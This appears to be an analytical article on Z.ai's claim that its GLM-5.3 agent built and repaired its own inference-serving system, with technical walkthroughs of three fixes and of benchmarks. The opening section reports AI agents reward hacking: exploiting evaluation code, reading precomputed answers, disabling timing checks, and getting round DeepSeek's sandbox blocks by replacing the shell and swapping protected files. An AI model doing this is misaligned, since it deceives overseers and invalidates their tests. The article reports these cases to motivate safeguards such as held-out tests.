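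In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels for Nvidia GPUs. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over common operations, but outside users tried the kernels and found that some of the speedups were false. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It then tightened the evaluation and revised its results.

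METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a more elaborate case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was asked to speed up a kernel. Instead, it searched the running program for the answer that the scoring code had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the accelerator to finish. METR found cheating in about 30% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. It suggested that the rates differed because o3 could see the full scoring code in RE-Bench.

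A correct final answer is poor evidence that an agent worked honestly. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新论文公开 Agent 训练，梁文锋署名* describes shortcuts that agents took while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained them in sandboxes, isolated environments for running code. Some agents downloaded existing solutions from the internet or installed newer versions of software that already contained the fix. One replaced the program that runs typed commands and tried to intercept the answers. After DeepSeek blocked this method, an agent swapped the contents of a protected file into one it controlled, damaging the file system. Checks of the final outputs did not reveal the shortcuts, because the answers were right. DeepSeek now restricts access to files, even for agents with full administrator rights, and tightly controls their network connections.

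Z.ai takes similar precautions when it evaluates its own models. According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, the company removed the code's change history in a cybersecurity test of 1,507 tasks and allowed access to only a few approved websites "to prevent the agent from cheating".

None of the reports on the Infra Agent describes it gaming a test. Live traffic would also have exposed the crudest tricks, since a kernel that skipped its calculation would have given users nonsense. Subtler shortcuts could go unnoticed, such as a kernel that loses as much precision as the tolerance allows or runs well only at the input lengths in the benchmark.

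Dense feedback makes this problem harder to avoid because the agent must run the tests constantly and learns a lot about them. A sensible safeguard would be to keep some tests where the agent can't access them, with different inputs and separate timing code, and run them only before a release.

### What human reviewers can catch

A reviewer who reads a change can often tell when an agent has edited a test, removed a check, exceeded its limits or written special code for the benchmark's inputs. Concurrency and rounding errors are much harder to spot by reading. One of Z.ai's repairs released a lock so that another thread could run during a cache transfer. Such an edit may be only a few lines long, but a reviewer has to know what data the threads share to approve it safely, and a mistake might cause a failure only once in millions of requests. For both kinds of error, the reviewer depends mainly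 on tests, which may miss the same faults as the reviewer if the same team wrote them.

Agents also produce changes faster than people can read them. In August, LMSYS described infer-forge, another system in which agents do inference engineering. Between April and July, the most tasks one engineer had running at once rose from two to nine. If that engineer divided an eight-hour day equally, each task would get 53 minutes of attention instead of four hours. Infer-forge partly compensates by recording the evidence behind each result and splitting large projects into pieces that people can verify separately. One project to serve a DeepSeek model was split into 38 pieces.

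Z.ai saves reviewers' time by concentrating on high-risk changes. This is reasonable, but it means that somebody has to sort the changes correctly first. The reports on Tang's thread do not explain who does the sorting, how many changes the agent made or how many the reviewers rejected. Low-risk changes matter in large numbers. If 200 of them went through without review, and each had a 1% chance of containing a fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such fault would be

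1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Operators usually release changes to a small share of users first and make sure they can quickly go back to the old version. The Ox Alpha preview may have served a similar purpose for Z.ai.

On the day of Z.ai's announcement, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions called for verified testing environments to ensure that updates are safe and beneficial before anyone deploys them. They made the recommendation in a paper on recursive self-improvement, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. Z.ai's tests are a step in this direction, though most of what Tang described concerns speed and numerical accuracy. A change could pass tests of both and still introduce a security hole.

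Z.ai says that goals, boundaries and decisions about risk stay with people. Tang expects engineers to move from solving problems to designing the feedback that agents use to solve them. But the company has also said that the model is "moving steadily toward replacing us". These statements are compatible if the work being replaced is diagnosis and coding. Designing feedback is also engineering work, however, and Z.ai is already automating some of it in training. Baseten reports that research agents turned real workflows into practice tasks for GLM-5.3. According to AI普瑞斯, Z.ai said in its fundraising announcement that it wants agents to attempt new tasks, write the programs that check the answers and confirm that the tasks are solvable.

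Using that approach on the serving system would let the agent write both the code and its tests. Engineers could still set the goals and approve risky changes, but they would be judging those changes on evidence the agent had produced about its own work.

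## Three repairs in detail

Z.ai illustrated this way of working with three faults that the Infra Agent had traced and repaired. The published accounts describe each repair in only a few sentences, but most of the software involved is public, and its code and documentation provide much of the missing detail.

### Lost accuracy on long inputs

The first fault was in Kimi Delta Attention, which 34 of the model's 45 layers use. According to AI普瑞斯, results drifted further from the correct values as inputs got longer. The fault appeared in the code for context parallelism, which splits one long input among several chips.

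KDA is awkward to split. Every token changes the state table, so a chip with the second half of an input seems to need the finished table from the first half before it can start. zhiyuan1i, a collaborator on Flash Linear Attention, an open-source library of kernels for KDA and similar designs, sets out the mathematics that avoids this wait. However many tokens a stretch of text contains, its whole effect on the table S has the form

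S′ = M S + B,

where M determines how much of the old contents survives and in what form, and B is what the new tokens add. Neither M nor B depends on S. All the chips can therefore compute their own M and B at the same time, each starting from an empty table. They then exchange the results, and each chip works through the earlier stretches in order to find the table it should have started from.

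As a simplified example, suppose M and B are single numbers instead of tables. The first chip has B = 4, the second has M = 0.5 and B = 3, and the third has M = 0.8 and B = 2. The second chip should have started from 4, the third from 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5, and a fourth from 0.8 × 5 + 2 = 6. In GLM-5.3-Flash, M and B are each a table of 128 × 128 numbers for each of the 64 heads in a KDA layer. At four bytes per number, each chip has to share about 8.4 megabytes per layer, no matter how long its stretch is.

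Each merge uses the result of the one before, so an early error carries over into all the later ones. Z.ai's errors came from TF32, a number format that Nvidia introduced to speed up matrix multiplication. TF32 covers the same range as the standard 32-bit format, FP32, but keeps only 10 of the 23 bits that give a number its precision. Just above 1, neighbouring TF32 values are about 0.001 apart, so rounding can move a number by up to 0.0005, or 0.05%.

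If 64 merges each add an error of that size in the same direction, the total is

(1 + 0.0005)⁶⁴ − 1 ≈ 3%.

If the directions are random, the errors partly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of merges:

√64 × 0.0005 = 0.4%.

The same sums for FP32 and the 16-bit format BF16 show how much the choice matters.

| Format | Precision bits stored | Largest rounding error | After 64 merges, all errors adding | After 64 merges, random errors |
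|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.4% | 28% | 3% |
| TF32 | 10 | 0.05% | 3% | 0.4% |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000006% | 0.0004% | 0.00005% |

In a real model, M usually shrinks the old contents of the table, and the old errors shrink with them. Heads that forget quickly therefore lose little accuracy. The loss is mainly in heads that hold information for a long time, and the model needs those heads to recall something from the beginning of a long document.

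An operator may well use more chips for longer inputs, which means more merges, but that alone does not explain why the drift grew with input length. Each chip also builds its own M by multiplying the tables for many short blocks, typically 64 tokens long. An input of a million tokens has 15,625 such blocks. If every multiplication rounded to TF32 and no error faded, even random errors would reach √15,625 × 0.0005, or about 6%.

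According to 爱范儿, the agent compared the results of different execution paths and narrowed the fault down to how precision is handled when the system passes on and merges states. The accounts do not list the individual comparisons. An engineer would probably begin by running the same input with and without splitting. If the two outputs agree on short inputs but drift apart on long ones, the next step is to compare each chip's M and B, and then the table after every merge. If the tables differ a little more after each merge, the merging is the likely cause. Repeating the merges in full FP32 would confirm this, because the drift should then disappear.

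Comparing implementations is a standard way to find this sort of fault. In *fix blackwell gdn accuracy issue*, Observer007 (2026) repaired a kernel for Gated DeltaNet, a close relative of KDA, on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Another user had written a test comparing two versions of the kernel with the one in Flash Linear Attention. One version differed from it by 0.00003 on average and the other by 0.0028, more than 90 times as much. The test showed which version was faulty but could not identify the cause, a reference to the wrong list element, which Observer007 called "a deeply hidden bug".

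### Pull request 1180

Z.ai's repair is now part of Flash Linear Attention, as pull request 1180. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base that maintainers can review and merge. This repair is the only one of the three that Z.ai has tied to a numbered public change. Neither 爱范儿 nor AI普瑞斯 says who submitted it, which lines it changed, what tests came with it or whether its description mentions an AI. GitHub, which hosts the project, numbers requests in order, and number 740 dates from 9 February 2026, so number 1180 was opened between then and Z.ai's announcement on 17 September.

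Number 740 also gives a good idea of what Z.ai's change may have been, because it dealt with nearly the same problem. In *add KCP.md; fix fp32 precision in M matrix chain*, zhiyuan1i (2026) stopped the library from rounding to BF16 while it multiplied the M tables together, by converting the numbers to FP32 in the kernels that compute M and in the kernel that merges the chips' results. The change also added a guide to the method, *Context Parallel of Linear Atttention*, which warns that the chain of multiplications "must stay in fp32 to avoid accumulated precision loss".

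Even so, Z.ai later found TF32 rounding in the same chain. The likely cause is Triton, the programming language used for most of the library's kernels. On chips that support TF32, Triton normally uses it to multiply FP32 tables unless the programmer asks for full precision. Consistent with this, Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of flash-linear-attention* lists a change that switches Triton's default to full precision on Nvidia chips without TF32. A programmer could therefore heed the guide's warning, store every number in FP32, and still lose 13 of the 23 precision bits in each multiplication. If this happened, the repair may have been as small as one extra setting on a few multiplications.

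The February tests would probably have missed such a fault. They used inputs of about 10,000 tokens and accepted a relative difference of up to 5% for KDA. Over the 160 blocks in a 10,240-token input, random TF32 errors would come to roughly 0.6%. The fault only becomes serious on much longer inputs, and Z.ai was preparing to serve inputs a hundred times as long as those in the tests.

The repair may not have had much to do with Chinese chips. Flash Linear Attention describes its code as verified on Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, with separate installation instructions for Huawei's Ascend, and presents context parallelism as a training feature. According to the guide, the split version of KDA can neither take in an existing state nor return the final one. A serving system needs the final state because decode starts from it, so Z.ai must have either extended this code or used a related part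 of the library. zhiyuan1i describes one such part, which merges states in the same way to spread a long input over the processors inside a single chip. If the fault was in shared code, people training KDA models on Nvidia GPUs benefit from the repair too.

The project merged the change, which is reasonable evidence that the fault was real. Songlin Yang and Yu Zhang, whom the project lists as the library's authors, are also among the creators of KDA, so the project has people who can judge such a change. But review there can be light. zhiyuan1i opened and merged the February change on the same day, and the comments on it came from two automated AI reviewers. The merge also does not show who found the fault or how much it had affected users.

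Z.ai has not published any scores from before and after the repair. *Add two-level accumulation for SM90 FP8 FWD to mitigate long-context accuracy drops* (jmkuebler, 2025) describes a comparable fault. When an attention kernel ran in FP8 on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the hardware added up products with less than full FP32 precision. The model then did drastically worse on "needle in a haystack" tests, in which it must find a fact hidden in a long text. The fix was to regularly move the partial sums into a more precise running total. Running the same kind of test on GLM-5.3-Flash, with and without pull request 1180, would show how much Z.ai's repair helped.

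### A lock that held up cache transfers

The second fault slowed the system but did not reduce accuracy. While a prefill machine works through the model's layers, it has to send each token to the chips that hold the experts selected for it. DeepEP, an open-source library from DeepSeek, does this in a step called dispatch. The machine also has to send each request's finished cache to a decode machine. Mooncake, the serving platform behind Moonshot's Kimi, makes such transfers using RDMA, according to slides hosted by the IETF, an internet standards body. With RDMA, network hardware copies data directly from one machine's memory to another's. The main processor does little more than start the copying and check when it has finished, so a transfer should be able to run alongside other work.

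In Z.ai's system, the transfers never overlapped with dispatch. 爱范儿 reports that they added more than 30% overhead in some scenarios. The agent traced the function calls from Python into C++ and found that the code for communication within a server never released Python's global interpreter lock (GIL).

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program can run alongside others. In the standard version of Python, a thread must hold a lock called the GIL to run Python code, and only one thread can hold it at a time. When a thread calls a C++ function from Python, it keeps the lock unless the function releases it. If the function waits for data from other chips while still holding the lock, no other thread can run Python code, including the thread that should start the next cache transfer. The transfer then has to wait for dispatch to finish, even though the network and most of the processor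 are free.

This would be hard to spot by reading the code on either side of the boundary. The Python code makes an ordinary call to a communication library, which is expected to take a while. The C++ function waits for its data and returns the right answer. A timeline of both operations shows the clue, which is that each transfer begins just after a dispatch ends.

In the usual repair, the function releases the lock before it starts waiting and takes it back before it touches any Python data. Both accounts specifically mention the path within a server, which suggests that DeepEP's path between servers already released the lock. If so, the agent could have copied the pattern from there.

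The benefit of overlapping depends on how long the transfers take compared with the rest of the work. If a transfer takes 30 milliseconds and the other work takes 100, the machine needs 130 milliseconds to do them one after the other, but only 100 if they overlap completely. That cuts the time by 23% and raises throughput by 30%. If the transfer took 150 milliseconds, overlapping could save at most 100 milliseconds.

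The same 30 milliseconds is 30% of the other work but 23% of the total time, so either "over 20%" or "over 30%" could fairly describe this overhead. If Z.ai meant 30% of the total, the repair helped more, because a 30-millisecond transfer would then accompany only 70 milliseconds of other work, and hiding it would raise throughput by 43%. It is unclear from the accounts which base Z.ai used. The reported overhead after the repair was under 1%, which means nearly all of the transfer time was hidden.

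An overhead above 30% is surprisingly large for this model. A 400-gigabit network link can carry the 1.3-gigabyte cache for 100,000 tokens in 26 milliseconds. Eight chips, each working at ten times the average rate of the Ox Alpha preview, would need about a second to read that many tokens. Copying would then take less than 3% as long as reading. Z.ai's links may have been much slower than this, or most of the overhead may have come from transfers waiting to start. The "some scenarios" may also have been unusual, with many short requests or with inputs mostly in the cache already, leaving little to read.

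Engineers working on Nvidia hardware have found similar losses. LMSYS removed several points where the GPU and CPU had to wait for each other, which made serving GLM-5.2 to a single user 11% faster. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a larger gain in serving the same model on 24 B300 GPUs with separate prefill and decode machines. Batches that mixed requests in different states could not use the system's fastest way of launching kernels. Each part worked properly, and the fault was in how they were connected. Keeping the batches uniform cut the average time per output token from about 40 milliseconds to 22, the biggest improvement in the project.

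### The same normalisation four times

The third repair was to a decode kernel. 爱范儿 reports that the kernel performed the same set of normalisations four times because of how it divided its work. The agent reorganised the calculation, and the kernel became 1.71 times faster.

Normalising a list of numbers means rescaling it to a standard size. For example, KDA divides each query and key by its length, so the list (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A kernel normally cuts its work into blocks to use more of a chip's processors at once. Z.ai has not identified the kernel, but KDA's state table shows how the repetition could arise. Suppose a kernel splits the 128 columns of a table into four blocks of 32. Each block updates different columns, but all four need the same complete key and query. If each block normalises them separately, the kernel repeats the same calculation four times.

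This is not necessarily a mistake. Sharing one result among several processors takes time, and when there are few requests, four small blocks keep more of the chip busy than one large one. But with 30 requests and eight heads per chip, there are already 240 tables to update, and cutting each into four may only add repeated work. The best division depends on the batch size and the chip.

If the kernel's running time was proportional to the amount of calculation, and removing three of the four normalisations was the only saving, normalisation must have taken about 55% of the original running time to account for the speed-up. That is a lot for such a simple operation, so the new arrangement probably also saved something else, such as repeated reads from memory.

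The idea for the change came from code people had already written. The agent read kernels in SGLang, Flash Linear Attention and DeepGEMM (DeepSeek's library for multiplying matrices) and condensed the techniques it found into what Z.ai calls "optimization skeletons". Z.ai has not published any of them, but a skeleton presumably describes a situation and a way to rearrange the calculation, without the details that tie it to a particular chip. One might cover loops that multiply every term by the same number, where adding up the terms first and multiplying once takes less computation. Another might cover computing a value once when several blocks need it.

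This approach makes sense for a chip with little documentation. Most of the code in these libraries targets Nvidia GPUs and may not run well on other hardware, but the reasoning behind it often still applies. The agent has to test whether each technique helps on the new chip, since one that saves arithmetic there may use too much memory. The agent gained this kind of knowledge by reading the work of engineers, who build it up over years, so this repair shows more skill in applying known techniques than in inventing them.

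A kernel that becomes 1.71 times faster does not make the whole system 1.71 times faster. If a kernel takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

If a kernel takes 20% of decode time, making it 1.71 times as fast speeds up decoding by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 1.71) ≈ 1.09, a gain of 9%. The gain would be about 2% if the kernel took 5% of the time, and about 26% if it took 50%. Z.ai has not said what share of decode time its kernel took.

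The formula also explains why some kernels matter much more than others. The vLLM recipe for *GLM-5.3-Flash* includes an option that runs the model's experts in a single DeepGEMM kernel. On eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, this option produced 22% to 44% more output tokens per second than the default. A 44% gain requires removing about 31% of the total time, which is possible only for an operation as large as the experts' calculations. However much the agent improved a small normalisation kernel, it could not save nearly that much time.

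### Difficulty and contribution to the overall gain

A skilled engineer could probably have made all three repairs, and most of the difficulty in each was finding the cause. Finding the cause of the rounding error required understanding how KDA merges its states and knowing that a multiplication of FP32 numbers may not run in FP32. This might take someone familiar with the library a day or two, mostly to build good comparisons on long inputs, and could easily take someone new to KDA a week.

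The lock would take less time for an engineer who had dealt with the problem before, perhaps a few hours from seeing the timeline to testing a repair. An engineer without that experience could spend days adjusting the network settings instead. Fixing the repeated normalisation is routine for a kernel specialist with a good profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time, but the poor documentation of Z.ai's chips would have slowed the work. These are rough estimates, and Z.ai has not said how long the agent spent on any of the three repairs.

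The repairs cover an unusual range of fields: numerical precision, the workings of Python and kernel design. Specialists in these are often different people, and a company in a hurry may not have all of them free in the same two weeks. An agent competent in all three would be useful even if it were no better than the specialist in any of them.

The repairs explain only a small part of the 3.2-fold gain in throughput. The first contributed nothing to it, and may have cost a little speed, since full FP32 multiplication is slower than TF32. The other two probably affected different machines, because cache transfers hold up prefill and the kernel runs during decode. Suppose that 50 out of every 100 chips do each job, that slow transfers affected all of the prefill work, and that the kernel took 20% of the decode time. For the same traffic, Z.ai would then need

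50 ÷ 1.29 + 50 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 85 chips.

That is a gain of about 18%, and other changes would have to supply a further factor of 2.7. Far more generous assumptions still leave a shortfall. If the transfers had taken 30% of total time, the kernel had accounted for all the rest, and both repairs had applied to the same machines, the gain would have been about 1.43 × 1.71 ≈ 2.4.

Most of the improvement must therefore have come from elsewhere. 爱范儿 gives the threefold figure at the end of a list of larger changes, including ReplaySSM, tensor parallelism, the mixed-precision cache and the separate pools of machines. Several of these free up memory for larger batches. Doubling the batch size can nearly double decoding throughput, which no repair to a minor kernel can do. Z.ai has described how the agent searched for the three faults, but has not explained in similar detail who designed the larger changes.

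## How much of the work the agent did

In its September post, Z.ai credits GLM with less of the work than the title, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement: How GLM Built Its Own Inference Infrastructure*, implies if read literally. Other descriptions of the agent's role range from helping the engineers to doing everything.

### Six descriptions of one job

The central sentence of the post credits the Infra Agent with "much of the work". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes it in *Import AI 474*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. "Much" could mean a third of the work or nine-tenths, and Chinese news outlets interpreted it in different ways.

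| Date (2026) | Where the description comes from | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| August | Z.ai's release text for GLM-5.3-Flash | "assisted engineers" |
| The week before the post | Z.ai's fundraising announcement, as reported by AI普瑞斯 | would "assist" in developing and optimising the software (a plan) |
| 17 September | Z.ai's post, as quoted by Clark | "much of the work" |
| 17 September | Tang's thread, as reported by 吕 | most of the work |
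| 17 September | Tang's thread, as reported by 爱范儿 | took part, proposed optimisations and made some of the code changes |
| 17 September | A report by the news agency 财联社 (Cailianshe), carried by 东方财富网 | completed the design, debugging and optimisation |

The last description makes the strongest claim and is the least reliable. 澎湃新闻 printed an identical sentence, so both outlets probably took it from a single press text, and it counts as one claim. The description also conflicts with Z.ai's post, which leaves the objectives and the system's boundaries to engineers and credits the agent with "analysis, hypotheses, and code changes".

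Z.ai described its models' role cautiously in the fundraising announcement. It had finished, or nearly finished, the work on the serving system by that week, but it told investors only that its models would assist engineers and gradually take part in upgrading the infrastructure. Listed companies tend to word such documents carefully because regulators can punish misleading statements.

吕 and 爱范儿 were summarising the same thread. Their versions differ less than they seem to, because an agent can do most of the analysis while doing only some of the coding.

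### Design, diagnosis, code and approval

There is little evidence that the agent chose the design. 爱范儿 attributes the larger changes, such as ReplaySSM and the separate pools of machines, to Z.ai's team and does not describe the agent proposing any of them. The boundaries the engineers set would also have settled many design questions in advance. For example, once they had decided to extend SGLang and to run prefill and decode on different machines, the agent could improve the transfers between those machines but could not eliminate them. According to Clark, Z.ai says near the end of its post that people still have the advantage in higher-level design decisions, and that "humans should continue to hold that line for a long time to come".

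GLM models can change a design when trials are quick. In the April demonstration with the vector database, GLM-5.1 first searched all the data for every query. Around its 90th attempt it switched to grouping similar entries and searching only the relevant groups, and around the 240th it added a rough sorting step before the precise one. The Decoder reports that Z.ai counted six such changes of approach, all of which the model made by itself. The final database answered 21,500 queries a second, against a previous best of 3,547 by Claude Opus 4.6, though Claude had only 50 rounds and GLM-5.1 had no limit. A wrong turn in that test took only a few minutes, while experimenting with the layout of a 100,000-chip cluster would be far more expensive.

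The evidence that the agent did the diagnosis is much stronger. Z.ai named a specific cause for each of the three faults, and each cause fits the symptoms. For the slow cache transfers, 爱范儿 credits the agent with both noticing the problem and finding its cause. The engineers still deserve part of the credit, because a timeline that shows two operations running one after the other already provides much of the diagnosis. But tracing the problem from there to an unreleased lock in another programming language is real diagnostic work. Z.ai picked the examples, so it is unclear how typical these successes were.

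The agent certainly wrote code, but its share depends on which code is counted. In its post, Z.ai credits the agent with the code changes in the optimisation loop, but engineers may have written parts of the system outside that loop. Much of the finished engine's code probably came from SGLang, which supplied the base.

People decided what to release, at least for risky changes, and no published account contradicts this. It is unclear whether an engineer also approved each low-risk change or whether passing the tests was enough. If passing was enough, the agent in effect released some of its own work.

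### The figures Z.ai has not published

The most obvious gap is a count of changes by author. Software teams record who made each change, so Z.ai should be able to produce one, but it would need careful reading. Suppose the agent made 90 small changes that each raised throughput by 0.2%, and engineers made ten large ones that each raised it by 10%. Together they would give

1.002⁹⁰ × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 1.20 × 2.59 ≈ 3.1,

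which is close to the gain that Z.ai reported. The agent would have made 90% of the changes. Its share of the gain would be only about 16%, measured on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. By that measure, the estimated 18% gain from the lock and kernel repairs comes to about a seventh of the 3.2-fold improvement.

A record of failed attempts would show how independently the agent worked. It may have found the lock with its first hypothesis, or it may have produced 30 wrong explanations before an engineer pointed it towards the right one. The repair, and the sentence describing it in a blog post, would be the same in either case.

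Z.ai has also not said how many engineers took part, so the two weeks could represent ten person-weeks of work with five people or 120 with 60. That total should include the work of building the tests, even if some of it was done before the two weeks began. If most of the effort went into the tests, the agent did a smaller share of the labour than of the code, though Z.ai can reuse the tests and may make up for that effort later.

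Z.ai also didn't report how much the computing cost. The agent used accelerators to run GLM-5.3 and to test its changes, and Z.ai could otherwise have used those chips to serve customers. In November OpenAI said its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, ten engineers would use $336,000 worth in 14 days. Z.ai's costs were probably lower, since its models are cheap, but an agent saves money only if running it costs less than the engineering time it saves.

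### Why two weeks proves little

The last missing item is a comparison with a similar team working without the agent. The work took two weeks, so the agent made it 1.5 times faster if such a team would have needed three weeks, and five times faster if it would have needed ten. An experienced team might even have taken the same two weeks, especially with the software Z.ai already had for other Chinese chips.

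Two-week projects are not unusual in this field. The SGLang developers' tuning of GLM-5.2, which LMSYS described in July, took two weeks, though they had an easier job on Nvidia GPUs with mature software. They may also have had help from agents, which LMSYS engineers were already using for inference work.

An earlier fault at Z.ai allows a rougher comparison. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of an earlier company post, reports that GLM-5 users began to see garbled text, repetition and stray rare characters during complicated coding tasks. The fault appeared only under heavy load, in three to five of every 10,000 cases, and Z.ai took weeks to trace it. With the Infra Agent, Z.ai traced three faults in less than two weeks while also getting a new service running.

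The difference can't simply be credited to the agent, because the faults were of very different kinds. The garbled text appeared in four of every 10,000 requests, so a tester has to send 2,500 requests on average to see one failure. To be 95% confident that a repair has lowered the failure rate, the tester needs about 7,500 successful requests in a row, all under realistic load. By contrast, a transfer that never overlaps with other work shows up in every timeline of the affected machines. The engineers who traced the garbled text were also looking after a service that handled hundreds of millions of coding requests a day, which limited their freedom to experiment.

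The earlier search may also have involved AI help. Z.ai wrote that before GLM-4.7, its staff used GLM for coding partly out of obligation. This implies that they found it useful from GLM-4.7 on, and that model came out before GLM-5. For a fairer comparison, Z.ai could restore the old software and have the Infra Agent look for the fault, provided that GLM-5.3 had not learned the answer in training.

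The impressions of the people involved cannot replace a controlled comparison. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. Agents are far better now, so the 19% is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to want a control group.

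### Tests of kernel work

Even without a control group, one can ask whether a model like GLM-5.3 is capable of such work. Z.ai had at least trained it on similar tasks. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, this training was meant to make the model take charge of a large job without a user dividing it up.

Z.ai tested an earlier version, GLM-5.1, on Level 3 of KernelBench, where models have to write faster replacements for whole neural networks built in PyTorch, a common framework. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.1 achieved a speed-up of 3.6 times in Z.ai's April test, compared with 2.6 for GLM-5, 2.8 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. The test ran to about 1,200 tool calls per model. GLM-5 stopped improving early, but GLM-5.1 kept improving.

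These numbers are large partly because ordinary PyTorch code is easy to speed up. It usually runs one operation at a time and writes each result to memory before starting the next, so a model can save much of the time just by merging operations. Serving engines normally have merged operations already.

*AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November, set a harder test that was closer to Z.ai's situation. Agents had to improve working kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. The kernels came from Huawei's libraries and the Ascend version of vLLM, and the input sizes came from real training and inference jobs. For each kernel, an agent could submit up to 80 versions, including failures. The test system compiled each version, compared its output with a trusted result and timed it on a chip.

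The full benchmark has 48 kernels in three batches of increasing difficulty. So far the researchers have published results for the 17 in the easiest batch. They tested six models in three coding tools (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), though not in every combination, and summarised each combination's results with a geometric mean:

mean speed-up = (S₁ × S₂ × … × S₁₇)^(1/17),

where S is the speed-up on one kernel, or 1 if the agent found no improvement. An agent that doubled the speed of four kernels and left the other 13 unchanged would score 2^(4/17) ≈ 1.18. About 70% of the combinations scored below 1.2.

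Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code sped up all 17 kernels and more than doubled the speed of seven. GPT-5.6 in Codex also sped up all 17, with a mean speedup of about 1.69x, and more than doubled the speed of three. Clark ranks GLM-5.3 third among the models, behind these two, and notes that it did well in Claude Code.

Current agents can therefore readily achieve the speed-up of 1.71 that Z.ai reported on one kernel. It was probably easier to achieve than a similar gain in AscendGYM, because Z.ai's kernel was for a new model and may have had little tuning. The choice of which result to publish also matters, since an agent that works on 17 kernels and gains little on most of them can still produce one large speed-up. If Z.ai's chips are not Huawei's, the comparison with AscendGYM is even less exact.

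One AscendGYM task includes a normalisation step that a small Qwen model runs 56 times per pass, taking up 8.77% of the computing time. Making this step's kernel 1.71 times faster would speed up the whole pass by a little under 4%. The share could be quite different for GLM-5.3-Flash, but the figure suggests that it takes many repairs of this kind to make a large difference.

The tools around the model had a large effect on its results. GPT-5.6 produced correct kernels for every task in all three coding tools, but its mean speed-up was 1.69 in Codex and only 1.05 in Claude Code. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, five written lessons from earlier optimisation runs. It scored higher with the lessons at every budget they tested, although the runs with and without lessons were timed slightly differently. Both results support Tang's view that much of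 the agent's success depended on what the engineers built around it. They also make it harder to say how much of the work GLM-5.3 did itself.

AscendGYM also reports the tokens and time spent per kernel, which Z.ai left out. In Claude Code, Opus 5 used a median of 6.6 million tokens to make a kernel 10% faster. A much smaller Qwen model in OpenCode took about 11.1 hours per kernel. Even at that pace, one agent working around the clock could get through 30 kernels in two weeks, and Z.ai could have run many agents at once, so two weeks is long enough for the kernel work.

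Kernels are only part of a serving system, and results on broader tasks are a reason for more caution. FrontierML, another benchmark that Clark describes, has 21 machine-learning tasks in which an agent chooses a design, buys data and computing time, trains a model and submits a working inference server. With $200 to spend on each task, a human researcher raised the average score by 66.1 points, Claude Opus 5.5 by 58.8, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, by 29.6. Kimi, working alone, therefore achieved less than half of the human's gain. GLM-5.3 is also an open-weight model, and Z.ai's account of its work has no human baseline.

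### How much work AI leads at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates what share of the research tasks given to agents by its staff the agents completed without help, taking into account how long each task would take a person. In October, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models.

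That last category is the closest to the Infra Agent's job, and 25% is low, particularly since OpenAI's agents probably run on stronger models than GLM-5.3. It does not refute Z.ai, whose agent did not work unaided. Engineers set its tasks and could step in when it got stuck, and its tests let it detect a failure and try again. If each attempt succeeds a quarter of the time and the tests reliably recognise success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

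1 − 0.75ⁿ,

or 68% after four attempts and 90% after eight. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it again, so the true figures would be lower. But an agent that usually fails can still get a lot done if failures are cheap and easy to spot.

Anthropic used a different measure in September, when it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. These models can rate far more work than people could review, but they may share the blind spots of the model they are judging, or apply too loose a standard for what counts as leading.

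Anthropic's June figure for Claude's share of merged code was more than 80%. That figure and the previous one are shares of different totals, but together they show that a model can write a far larger share of the code than the share of the work it leads. Even if GLM-5.3 wrote most of the new code for the serving system, it might have led only a minority of the project.

On the other hand, 26% is an average over a whole company, including research with vague goals and slow results. Z.ai's project had a clear target and quick tests, and Z.ai chose to publicise it, so the agent's share of the work could well be higher than a company-wide average.

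GLM-5.3 therefore plausibly did much of the diagnosis and coding on problems that engineers had set for it. Clark broadly accepts Z.ai's account and calls such stories "increasingly common", though he relied on the company's own post, and his employer makes similar claims about Claude. His headline is more restrained than Z.ai's. He writes that the company used GLM-5.3 to automate "some of its own infrastructure work".

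## Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement

Clark describes Z.ai's work as automating some infrastructure engineering, a description that would also fit many projects in which no AI improves itself. Recursive self-improvement is a stronger term, and companies and researchers use it in several ways.

### Where the term comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

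Good's first step holds up well. If a machine is a better designer than the people who built it, it should be able to improve on their best design, which is the machine itself. The later steps require each successor to be a good enough designer to find a further improvement, even when the easy ones are gone, and Good did not argue for this. A successor that thinks twice as fast as its designer but has the same ideas would reach the same designs in half the time and then stop.

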